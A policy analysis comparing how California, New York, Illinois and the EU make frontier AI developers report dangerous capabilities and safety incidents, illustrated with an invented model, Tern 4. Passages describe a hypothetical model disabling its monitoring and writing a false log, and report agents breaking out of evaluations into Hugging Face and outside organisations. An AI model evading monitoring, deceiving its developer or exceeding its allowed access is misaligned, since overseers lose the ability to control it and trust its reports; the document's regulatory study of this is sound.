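Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.

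Every frontier developer must report certain incidents, and must publish some basic facts when it releases a model. Only large developers must publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments and report on how they use their models internally. The fines, of up to $1 million per violation, also apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that fails to report an incident breaks the law but doesn't face a fine under it.

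The compute test includes fine-tuning and other training after the main run. The 500-billion-parameter model described earlier, at about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, is just below the threshold. If its developer uses 12 per cent more compute for reinforcement learning (training by reward), the model is covered. A model below the threshold isn't covered, however dangerous it is. The Legislature acknowledged in its findings that such models might one day need their own law. The state's Department of Technology must advise every year, starting by January 2027, on whether to update the definitions.

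SB 53 uses training compute to decide which developers have to report, but it doesn't make them report how much compute they used, so outsiders have to work out who is covered from what developers disclose. In January 2026 the only publicly known frontier developers were xAI and OpenAI, and only OpenAI counted as large, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Other companies may have passed the compute threshold without disclosing it.

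### The framework and its thresholds

A large developer must publish on its website a framework describing how it handles ten subjects, including outside testing, security for unreleased weights, and the risks of using its own models internally. The most important subject for capability warnings is how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk".

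Most of the law depends on that term. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
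- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form. The Institute for Law & AI points out that it also excludes cyberattacks that a person directs, however large. If a gang steers a model step by step through a hack of a power company, the definition doesn't cover it. Tern 4 is a harder case, because somebody gave it one instruction and left it alone for up to six hours. That is probably too little supervision to count as meaningful oversight, but a developer could argue otherwise.

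Under SB 53, each developer chooses its own thresholds. The law sets no minimum and doesn't require companies to use the same thresholds or comparable tests. It requires a developer to follow its own framework, and the state can fine one that doesn't. If a developer promised in its framework to tell the state about every threshold crossing, it would therefore have to do so. But no developer has to make that promise, and one that did could later remove it, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

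### The report at release

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. For a smaller developer, the report needs only seven items, none of which would help anyone judge whether the model is dangerous: the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use.

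A large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and whatever else it did to follow its framework. This is the only part of SB 53 that plainly requires a developer to publish something like a capability finding. But the law doesn't specify what a summary of results must contain. It might be enough to write "The model reached our High threshold for cyberattack" without describing the task or giving the number of runs. The developer can also remove details to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

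A bigger limitation is that developers have to publish a transparency report only when they deploy a model. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, and giving it to someone mainly to help develop or evaluate it doesn't count. A developer that keeps a model for its own staff never has to publish a report on it. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) notes that developers often run more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards.

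### The summary on internal use

SB 53 covers unreleased models through a separate, confidential report. Every three months, a large developer must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments it has made of catastrophic risk "resulting from internal use" of its models. The developer can choose another "reasonable" schedule if it tells the Office in writing, and SB 53 doesn't require the Office to approve that schedule.

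The catastrophic-risk summary is the only regular report under SB 53 that can reach the state before a model's release and without an incident. Developers largely decide whether it includes findings about a model's capabilities, because the law doesn't specify its contents. They need not name the model, quote a test result or describe a safeguard.

The phrase "resulting from internal use" is also ambiguous. It clearly covers the danger that a model used to write the company's code might sabotage that code or escape, but it may not cover a test showing what a criminal could do with the model after release. A developer might treat that test as preparation for release and put the result in the transparency report months later.

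The Office must restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and they are exempt from California's public records law. The Legislature expressly permitted the Office to pass incident reports to other authorities but gave no such permission for the summaries. An official might find another legal basis for sharing a summary, but a cautious one would more likely withhold it.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

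California requires any frontier developer, large or small, to report a "critical safety incident". The Legislature wrote in its findings that timely reports would help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. But the definition of an incident is much narrower than that. It covers four kinds of event, three of which require harm.

Under California's SB 53, one kind of critical safety incident that developers must report is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or altering or copying them without permission, that "results in death or bodily injury". Theft of the weights doesn't count unless at least one person is hurt or killed. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a model that could help design a pathogen, the developer would not have to file an incident report with California until somebody was hurt. SB 53's chapter on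 whistleblowers defines the same term separately, and that definition also covers incidents that damage property.

Another is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". This requires harm, but it isn't clear how much. Suppose a model gives expert help with a nerve agent that could have killed hundreds of people, and the attack kills three. One could argue that the risk materialised and caused three deaths, or that it never materialised, because a catastrophic risk is by definition a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. A developer's lawyers might well prefer the second reading, because the developer would then have nothing to report.

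Under SB 53, a developer must report loss of control of a frontier model if it causes death or bodily injury. The law doesn't define loss of control, but if nobody has been killed or injured, the developer has no duty to report on this ground, whatever the term means.

Only the clause on deceptive models applies even if no harm has occurred. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to evade controls or monitoring. The model must do this "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

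The exclusion applies, for example, when testers give a model a coding job and leave it able to switch off its monitoring software, to see what it will do. If the model turns the monitoring off and writes a false log entry to hide this, the developer has no duty to report it, because the developer designed the test to bring out this behaviour. If the model does the same thing during a real coding job, the developer probably must report it, provided that the risk condition is also met.

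The exclusion makes some sense because developers run many tests of this kind, and having to report every one that produced the behaviour would overwhelm the Office with reports and might discourage companies from looking. But these tests are also where a developer is most likely to see the behaviour early, so the exclusion keeps some of the best early evidence out of the incident reports.

It is less clear whether a developer must report deception that occurs during a test designed for another purpose. In July 2026, Narayan recounts, OpenAI agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation of their cyber skills. Most of them ran on an unreleased research model. If nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, only the clause on deception could apply. The exclusion for tests designed to elicit deception of the developer arguably wouldn't cover this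 one, because it was designed to test hacking skill. Whether OpenAI had to report the episode would then depend on whether the agents had deceived the company or merely escaped its notice, and on whether the episode showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. It isn't obvious how a regulator would answer either question.

Even read broadly, this clause covers only how a model behaves towards its developer. It doesn't cover a model that can help make a biological weapon and does so openly whenever a tester asks, because that model hasn't deceived anyone.

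### What the incident report contains and who sees it

The Office's reporting form must cover the date of the incident, why it meets the definition, a short and plain description, and whether it was connected with internal use of a model. The Office can presumably ask for more, such as the model's name, but the law doesn't require it to.

Developers file incident reports through an online portal run by the Office's cybersecurity centre. Developers also use it to submit the summaries on internal use, and members of the public can report incidents there, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The Office must review developers' incident reports and may review those from the public.

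Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must disclose it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. That authority does not have to be the Office of Emergency Services.

The 24-hour rule applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident. In practice, harm must already have happened and more must be about to follow, unless the case involves deception. The Institute for Law & AI reads the rule in much the same way. A developer that learns more later may send an amended report but doesn't have to.

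The Office or the state's Attorney General may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. Foreign governments aren't on the list, so a report would most naturally reach them through the federal government. Like the summaries, incident reports are exempt from the public records law.

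The public will see only an annual report with anonymised totals. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Until then, nobody outside the government will have an official count of the incidents developers have reported.

The Office may also accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of its own, if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. The federal rule doesn't have to make developers send reports to California, so the state could receive fewer than it does now.

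### New York

New York's RAISE Act originally required developers to report a wider range of incidents. According to the National Law Review, its list of safety incidents included the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorised use of a model. None of these depended on anyone being hurt. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) records that Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment producing the final version on 27 March 2026. The amendment repealed the original text and replaced it with one much closer to California's.

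New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines catastrophic risk and critical safety incident as California does. Stolen weights and loss of control therefore count as incidents only when they cause death or bodily injury. The clause on deceptive models is the only part of the incident definition that covers a risk before harm occurs, and it excludes behaviour in tests designed to elicit it. The compute and revenue thresholds are also the same, but New York covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts universities' academic research.

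New York's law differs from California's mainly in speed. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours, a fifth of the time California allows. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe so. A California developer that spends a month confirming an incident might argue that it only "discovered" the incident at the end of the month, but that argument would be much harder to make in New York. A reasonable belief that a model could cause an incident next year still doesn't start the 72 hours, because the developer must believe that an incident has already occurred.

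New York's reports contain the same four items as California's, and the 24-hour rule for imminent danger is also the same. Reports go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Governor Hochul announced its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). By mid-November, DIGIT had opened registration for large developers, and the state's Attorney General, Letitia James, had set up a separate unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

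A large developer registers by filing a statement of its names, addresses, main owners and three contact people, and renews it every two years or when something material changes. DIGIT will publish a list of those who have filed, which should make it easier to tell which companies consider themselves covered. The contacts must be ready to take questions from DIGIT or other government bodies, so an official following up on a vague report will at least know whom to call.

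Large developers must also send DIGIT the quarterly summaries on internal use. A developer can follow a different schedule only if DIGIT agrees to it.

New York gives its officials much more freedom than California to pass reports on. DIGIT may send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. In deciding, it can weigh how severe an incident was, what risks continue and whether agencies need to coordinate. The act doesn't define "governmental entities". Narayan argues that New York could already share reports confidentially with other states through a platform that financial regulators use. It is less certain whether the phrase could also cover a foreign government, and DIGIT would probably want legal advice before sharing reports with one.

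Both kinds of report are meant to be exempt from New York's freedom of information law, but the exemption for internal-use summaries refers to section 1421 of the act, while the duty to send them is in section 1422. A court would probably treat this as a drafting error, but a developer deciding how much detail to put in a summary might still want the Legislature to fix it.

DIGIT can also make rules, including rules for additional reporting where this would help safety and transparency. That power may matter more than anything in the current definition, because the office could ask for more without a new act. If DIGIT accepts a federal reporting rule in place of its own, developers must still send DIGIT a copy of each incident report when they send it to the federal government. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and here too they apply only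 to large developers.

### Illinois

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same four-part definition of a critical safety incident, so it also requires harm, with the same single exception.

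In Illinois, developers must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. Each report goes to both the Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. It must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description, and the state's form must also include a question about internal use. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as in California and New York.

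Illinois's rules on sharing reports follow California's. Either recipient may pass incident reports to the state legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but the act does not give them the same permission for internal-use summaries. Large developers send those summaries to the emergency agency every three months, or on another schedule the agency accepts. Both the reports and the summaries are exempt from the state's Freedom of Information Act.

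From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can see whatever it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. This could give an outsider access to the full test results, but the auditor's job is to check whether the developer has complied with the law's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and summaries. The auditor's report must cover compliance, any material departures from the rules, the developer's internal controls and the audit's methods, but it doesn't have to list dangerous capabilities.

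Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the emergency agency and the Attorney General. The developer can withhold the redacted parts even if officials ask for access to the report. An auditor might therefore read an alarming test result and confirm that the company handled it according to its framework, without the state learning anything more about the model.

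Lawyers disagree about when the Illinois transparency reporting duty begins. The act gives a start date of 2028 for the framework and the audit, but none for the transparency report. Davis Wright Tremaine lists only the framework and the audit as starting in 2028, while McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) puts transparency reporting in that year as well. A start before 2028 seems to fit the text better, but a large developer's transparency report has to summarise assessments made under its framework, which Illinois doesn't require until 2028. This may make little difference in practice, since a large developer already needs a framework for California.

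Illinois also requires the summaries in developers' transparency reports to be machine-readable. That would make it easier to compare companies if they reported comparable results.

### A laboratory finding with nobody hurt

Suppose it is March 2028 and all three laws are fully in force. Oakmere, a large frontier developer, has trained a model called Tern 4 with more than 10²⁶ operations. Oakmere's framework has a threshold for models that can take over a water utility without human help, and Tern 4 crosses it in the laboratory on 2 March. The model didn't deceive anyone, its weights are safe and nobody is hurt. About 60 employees can use it, and Oakmere plans to release it on 1 June.

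| | Incident report | Internal-use summary | Report at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | None | To the Office of Emergency Services, on the next quarterly date or on Oakmere's own reasonable schedule | On Oakmere's website by 1 June |
| New York | None | To DIGIT, on the next quarterly date or on a schedule DIGIT has agreed to | On Oakmere's website by 1 June |
| Illinois | None | To the emergency agency, on the next quarterly date or on a schedule the agency has accepted | On Oakmere's website by 1 June, with the summaries in machine-readable form |

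Crossing its threshold does not by itself require Oakmere to send anything to any state. If Oakmere sends its summaries at the end of each quarter, the next one is due on 31 March, four weeks after the finding. That summary has to mention Tern 4 only if Oakmere has assessed the risk of using the model internally. Oakmere might reasonably conclude that 60 trusted employees pose little risk to any water company and say so in a sentence, without describing the test. If Oakmere instead sends California a summary every six months, with the next due on 30 June, the state could learn of the result from Oakmere's website before it received the summary.

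The report at release must summarise the assessment and its result, so the public should learn by 1 June that Tern 4 reached the threshold, unless Oakmere can justify redacting that result. If Oakmere cancels the release and keeps the model for its own engineers, it never has to publish that report. Illinois's auditor might later see the test result while checking whether Oakmere followed its framework, but the audit report needn't describe the result.

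All three laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so Oakmere couldn't announce that Tern 4 had stayed below the threshold, but it could choose not to announce anything.

An employee could tell the state sooner. In California and Illinois, the law protects staff responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even before any harm occurs. Illinois also protects them if they go to the emergency agency. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions of its own. New York's general whistleblower law does cover dangers to public health and safety. These protections don't require employees to come forward. According to the Institute for Law & AI,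 California's protections don't cover the outside evaluators who may have run the test.

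## What the European Union collects

A developer that follows the European Union's code of practice for advanced AI has to give a regulator most of the information in the Tern 4 warning, along with samples of what the model did in each test. But the developer doesn't have to provide this until it releases the model in the EU, which may be months after the tests.

The code is voluntary. It supplements the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which binds every "provider" (roughly, a company that develops a model and offers it in the EU under its own name). Providers can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act. Their reports go to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive.

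### Which models the Act covers

The Act's heaviest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category based in principle on what a model can do. The definition, quoted in *Article 55*, covers risks that are specific to "high-impact capabilities" and could significantly affect the EU market, through the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

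In practice, the EU mostly sorts models by size. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimates that this much training cost tens of millions of euros in 2024. The threshold is a tenth of the American states', so the 500-billion-parameter model that falls just short in California is at nine times the European threshold. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, using criteria that include its measured capabilities and its number of users. The EU can therefore cover a small but dangerous model, but only if somebody tells the Commission about it.

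Because the threshold is low, the office may receive hundreds of reports and take longer to notice an important one. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter wrote, in a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that they had assumed the duties would fall on 5 to 15 providers. But they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and they urged the Commission to update the threshold or add other tests.

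### The notice under Article 52

*Article 52* of the EU's AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. Developers can work out their training compute in advance, according to Recital 112 of the Act (in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), so the notice may reach the Commission before anyone could have tested the finished model.

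The notice needs only enough information to show that the model meets the condition, usually a figure for training compute. A provider may also argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It could well include test results in that argument, but only those that support it.

The condition concerns a model's capabilities, and compute only creates a presumption that the model meets it. A provider would therefore also have to send a notice if its smaller model matched the best ones. The provider would have to show only that the model was among the most advanced, and would not have to list the dangerous things it could do. The notice gives someone drafting a warning the developer's name and a reason to ask questions.

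### Documentation and serious incidents

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request, according to the summary of Article 53 in *EU AI Act*. For a model with systemic risk, Annex XI of the Act requires this documentation to include evaluation results and, where applicable, a description of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. A capability finding should therefore be in the documentation, but the AI Office has to ask for it.

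Article 55 also requires the provider to evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, maintain adequate cybersecurity, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Of these duties, only incident reporting requires the provider to send the AI Office information without being asked.

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

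- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A breach of rights counts even if it injures no one, but it must already have happened. The word "indirectly" allows longer chains of causes but adds no new outcomes. When Tern 4 takes over a test copy of a water utility, none of the four outcomes has occurred. It would be hard even to call the event a malfunction, because the model did what the testers asked.

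### The Code and its signatories

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* specifies much of what the Act leaves open. Its Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, contains ten commitments for providers of models with systemic risk. Following them helps a provider demonstrate compliance with the Act but isn't conclusive evidence of it.

The European Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are following it. The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, Meta publicly refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was on the list.

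A provider that doesn't sign must still meet every obligation in Article 55, and must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". It could submit a report much like those that signatories send, or it could submit less information and argue that this is adequate. The Commission would then have to judge the submission without an agreed list of what it must contain.

### What a Model Report contains

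Under Commitment 7, a signatory must write a Safety and Security Model Report before placing a model on the market, meaning before first making it available in the EU. This is the closest thing in the EU's rules to a report of capabilities.

The report is based on "systemic risk tiers", the Code's version of capability thresholds, which the signatory sets out in its safety framework. The tiers must be measurable and describe what a model can do, and at least one must be a tier that the model has not reached. Signatories must always set tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. The first three match the main affected domains that a warning would name.

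Each company defines its own tiers. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the AI Office is enforcing rules against definitions that it has little power over and can't easily compare. Providers also don't have to disclose choices, such as when to stop testing, as decisions. The criticism is fair for comparisons between companies, but it has less force for a warning about one model, because the signatory has to justify its tiers and supply the test results behind its conclusions.

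The evaluation results are the most useful part of the Model Report. A signatory must include all results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and describe the tasks, the method, the scoring, and how the testers drew out the model's abilities. It must also compare the scores with human scores, where applicable, and across versions of the model. For each relevant evaluation, it must add at least five randomly chosen input and output samples, and more if the AI Office asks.

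Random samples let a reviewer check whether the model did the task or cheated the scoring. But if a model cheated in one run out of ten, five random samples would miss it about 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵), and a reviewer would need 29 samples for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. The AI Office would therefore often have to ask for more samples, though signatories must also send any record that materially affects the understanding of a risk.

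The Code also covers much of what a warning's confidence field needs. Evaluations must be rigorous and reproducible, and testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the likely misusers could. The Code lists "large enough sample sizes" and an account of how the test differs from real conditions only as examples of how to show rigour, so a signatory could leave out either. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one that has already been through the process, or the company searched early and couldn't find qualified evaluators. The Model Report includes the outside evaluators' reports as far as confidentiality agreements allow.

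The signatory reports mitigation status by describing every safeguard and its limitations, how the weights are protected, and which versions of the model it will release or use. It also compares the model's risk when safeguards are in place to the risk when testers have fully drawn out the model's abilities. A warning needs almost the same comparison. The Code lets a signatory express the risk as a word such as "moderate", but the report must still include the underlying test scores.

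The signatory must then explain why it considers the risks acceptable, how much safety margin it allowed, what would make its argument fail, and how outsiders influenced its decision to go ahead. If the signatory wrote that its argument depends on pump controllers staying off the internet, the AI Office would know whom to contact.

The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, unless national security laws that bind the signatory require them. This exception could remove the findings that most justify a warning. If the US government classified a test result on biological weapons, an American developer would have to leave it out of the copy it sent to the AI Office.

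### When the Model Report is due

Signatories must give the AI Office the Model Report by the time they place the model on the market. If the AI Office believes a signatory is acting in good faith, the full report can come up to 15 business days later, as long as the signatory sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must give the reasons for going ahead and any important changes in the wider risks, but not the evaluation results. The AI Office might therefore not see those results until about three weeks after the release.

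After release, a signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case that the risks are acceptable. Examples include new abilities from further training or better tools, a serious incident or near miss, and evidence that the original tests were misleading. If the signatory deliberately changes the model, it must finish the update before releasing the change. In other cases, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish.

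The provider then has five business days to send the update, counted from when it confirms the update through its own approval process. Suppose a customer finds that a model already on sale can break into water utilities when connected to a new tool. The provider might reasonably spend several weeks repeating the tests and getting the update approved before the five days begin.

Signatories must also send updated reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model's abilities haven't changed, if a more capable model is less than a month from release, or if the model is no riskier than one already assessed.

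A signatory's safety framework can arrive earlier. The signatory must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission under Article 52 and at least two weeks before release, then send an unredacted copy within five business days. The framework includes estimates of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. Such a forecast could give officials many months to prepare, although it may be a wide range of dates and doesn't show how confident anyone is in an actual test result.

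### Incident reports under the Code

Commitment 9 sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, counted from when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. The signatory only needs to suspect, with reasonable likelihood, that the model caused the outcome.

| Outcome | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
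| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The second row goes further than the Act. If a spy copies a model's weights, a signatory to the Code should report it within five days, even if nobody is hurt. A company that wanted to avoid reporting could point out that the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, and that the Code's glossary says the Act's definitions prevail. But a signatory would find it awkward to argue that weight theft wasn't reportable when the Code sets a deadline for reporting it.

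The initial report must cover:

1. when the incident began and ended;
2. the harm and who suffered it;
3. the chain of events;
4. the model involved;
5. the available material on the model's part in the incident;
6. what the company has done or will do in response;
7. what it recommends that the authorities do.

If the company doesn't know something yet, it records that. It must update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. The final report adds an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns, including near misses, which the Code defines as situations that could have become serious incidents but didn't. A near miss can require an updated Model Report, but it doesn't require a separate incident report.

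In November 2025, the Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents involving models with systemic risk. A common form should make the reports easier to compare and to pass between officials. The template doesn't expand what developers must report, so a developer that gets an alarming test result but has had no incident doesn't have to fill it in.

### An alert from the scientific panel

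Independent experts can also warn the AI Office about a dangerous capability. The AI Act's scientific panel has 60 members, most of them academics, according to the European Commission. Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel can do this without proof and before anyone has been harmed.

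An alert must give a contact at the provider, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. This is much less information than a capability warning needs, but the Commission can then use its powers to find out more. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), panel members may start work on an alert on their own initiative, but a majority of the panel must approve it. With all 60 seats filled, a majority is 31 votes. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to take measures, according to Springlex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025).

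This route is weak because the panel has few ways to learn of a danger. Its members can't work for providers, and they have no automatic access to unreleased models or to the reports that providers send. If a third of the panel agrees, a member leading one of its tasks can ask the AI Office to request information from a provider, but the AI Office may refuse. A member who also tests models professionally might already know of a finding, but a confidentiality agreement could stop them from using it. The route therefore seems better suited to dangers that outsiders can see, such as a new tool that makes a model on the market far more capable.

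After a special meeting on 9 October 2026, members of the scientific panel contributed questions to the information requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent losses of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission's account doesn't mention any qualified alert.

### Enforcement since August 2026

According to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand documents, obtain access to models for its own evaluations, require providers to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn. The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, which it had been holding for a year before the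 powers took effect.

The European Union used the new powers within weeks. The first requests asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, as Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world and asked, among other things, whether the companies run models in environments that the models can't break out of.

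The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, has since changed other parts of the Act. It is best known for delaying the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Before it was adopted, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explained that this delay did not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. The official text of Article 52, consolidated to 27 July 2026, has no passages marked as amended, so the notification duty is unchanged. The enforcement powers took effect on schedule.

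The AI Office may lack the people to use all this information. Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. The people who led the Code's drafting also wrote that nobody at the office had the job of following developments at the frontier and thinking through what they meant for its work.

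### What the AI Office would know about Tern 4

Suppose Oakmere has signed the Code and plans to release Tern 4 in the EU on 1 June 2028, the same day as in America. Its Article 52 notice has probably reached the Commission before the test on 2 March. Its framework may contain a tier for taking over a utility and a forecast of when a model will reach it. When the test succeeds, Oakmere doesn't have to tell the AI Office right away. Under the Code, a company whose model crosses a tier must apply the safeguards it planned and reassess the risk, but it reports later.

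By 1 June, the AI Office should have the Model Report, which would describe the successful runs on one network, the failures on the other two, the tests with safeguards on, and the outside evaluators' work. An official could draft nearly all of the warning from it. The report would mainly lack advice on what the receiving government should do and, unless Oakmere had surveyed its competitors, information on who else might soon have the capability. If Oakmere used the extra 15 business days, the test details would arrive around 22 June.

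The EU therefore already collects most of what a warning needs, at least from signatories, but not early enough. The Model Report would arrive 91 days after the finding, on the day customers could start using the model. In the invented warning, the sender asked for action within 30 days, and utilities could have finished that work two months before the release. The AI Office could demand the results earlier, but it would need some reason to suspect that they existed. After receiving them, it would still have to deal with the Act's confidentiality rules before sending anything abroad.

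### Models kept off the European market

The EU's system is weakest when a developer never releases the model in Europe. The Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. If Oakmere kept Tern 4 for its own engineers in America, the Model Report would never fall due, and Oakmere could argue that it owed no Article 52 notice either.

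There are also arguments for applying the Act to models used only inside a company. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the rules cover models used for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. Recital 97 of the Act goes further, stating that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. If Tern 4 wrote and maintained the software behind a product that Oakmere sold in Europe, the Commission would have a reasonable case for applying the rules. The case would be much weaker if Oakmere's staff used the model only for research, because a recital can guide how courts read the Act but can't override an exemption in its articles.

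The first real dispute concerns models that escaped during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic over a model that gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" doesn't apply to development and testing. An unnamed Commission official replied that the EU won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

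Even if the Commission wins that argument, it would gain authority only after a model escapes. By the official's own account, the Act would not cover a model that breaks into a replica of a water utility but stays inside its test environment. The AI Office has asked both companies about every case in which a model breached containment. This may reveal undisclosed cases, but the request doesn't cover dangerous abilities found in a well-run test, where the model stays contained.

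The AI Office might still learn something about Tern 4 from reports on an earlier model. If Oakmere already sold Tern 3 in Europe, the Model Report for Tern 3 would have to describe how Oakmere planned to develop that model over the next six months and how more advanced models might differ in their abilities. But the Code requires only a "high-level description", so Oakmere could probably comply by writing that future models would be better at cybersecurity tasks.

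## What the US federal government and China can require

The United States and China would each use their new channel to report on models built at home, so their officials would depend on what companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek have to tell their own governments. As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no law that makes developers report a dangerous capability. The federal government demanded such reports under an executive order, but only for about a year. China has binding reporting rules with deadlines as short as an hour, but they mostly cover damage to computer networks and the content that AI services produce.

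### The American duty that ended in January 2025

In Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from AI developers under the Defense Production Act. This 1950 law lets the president direct American industry and demand information from it for national defence.

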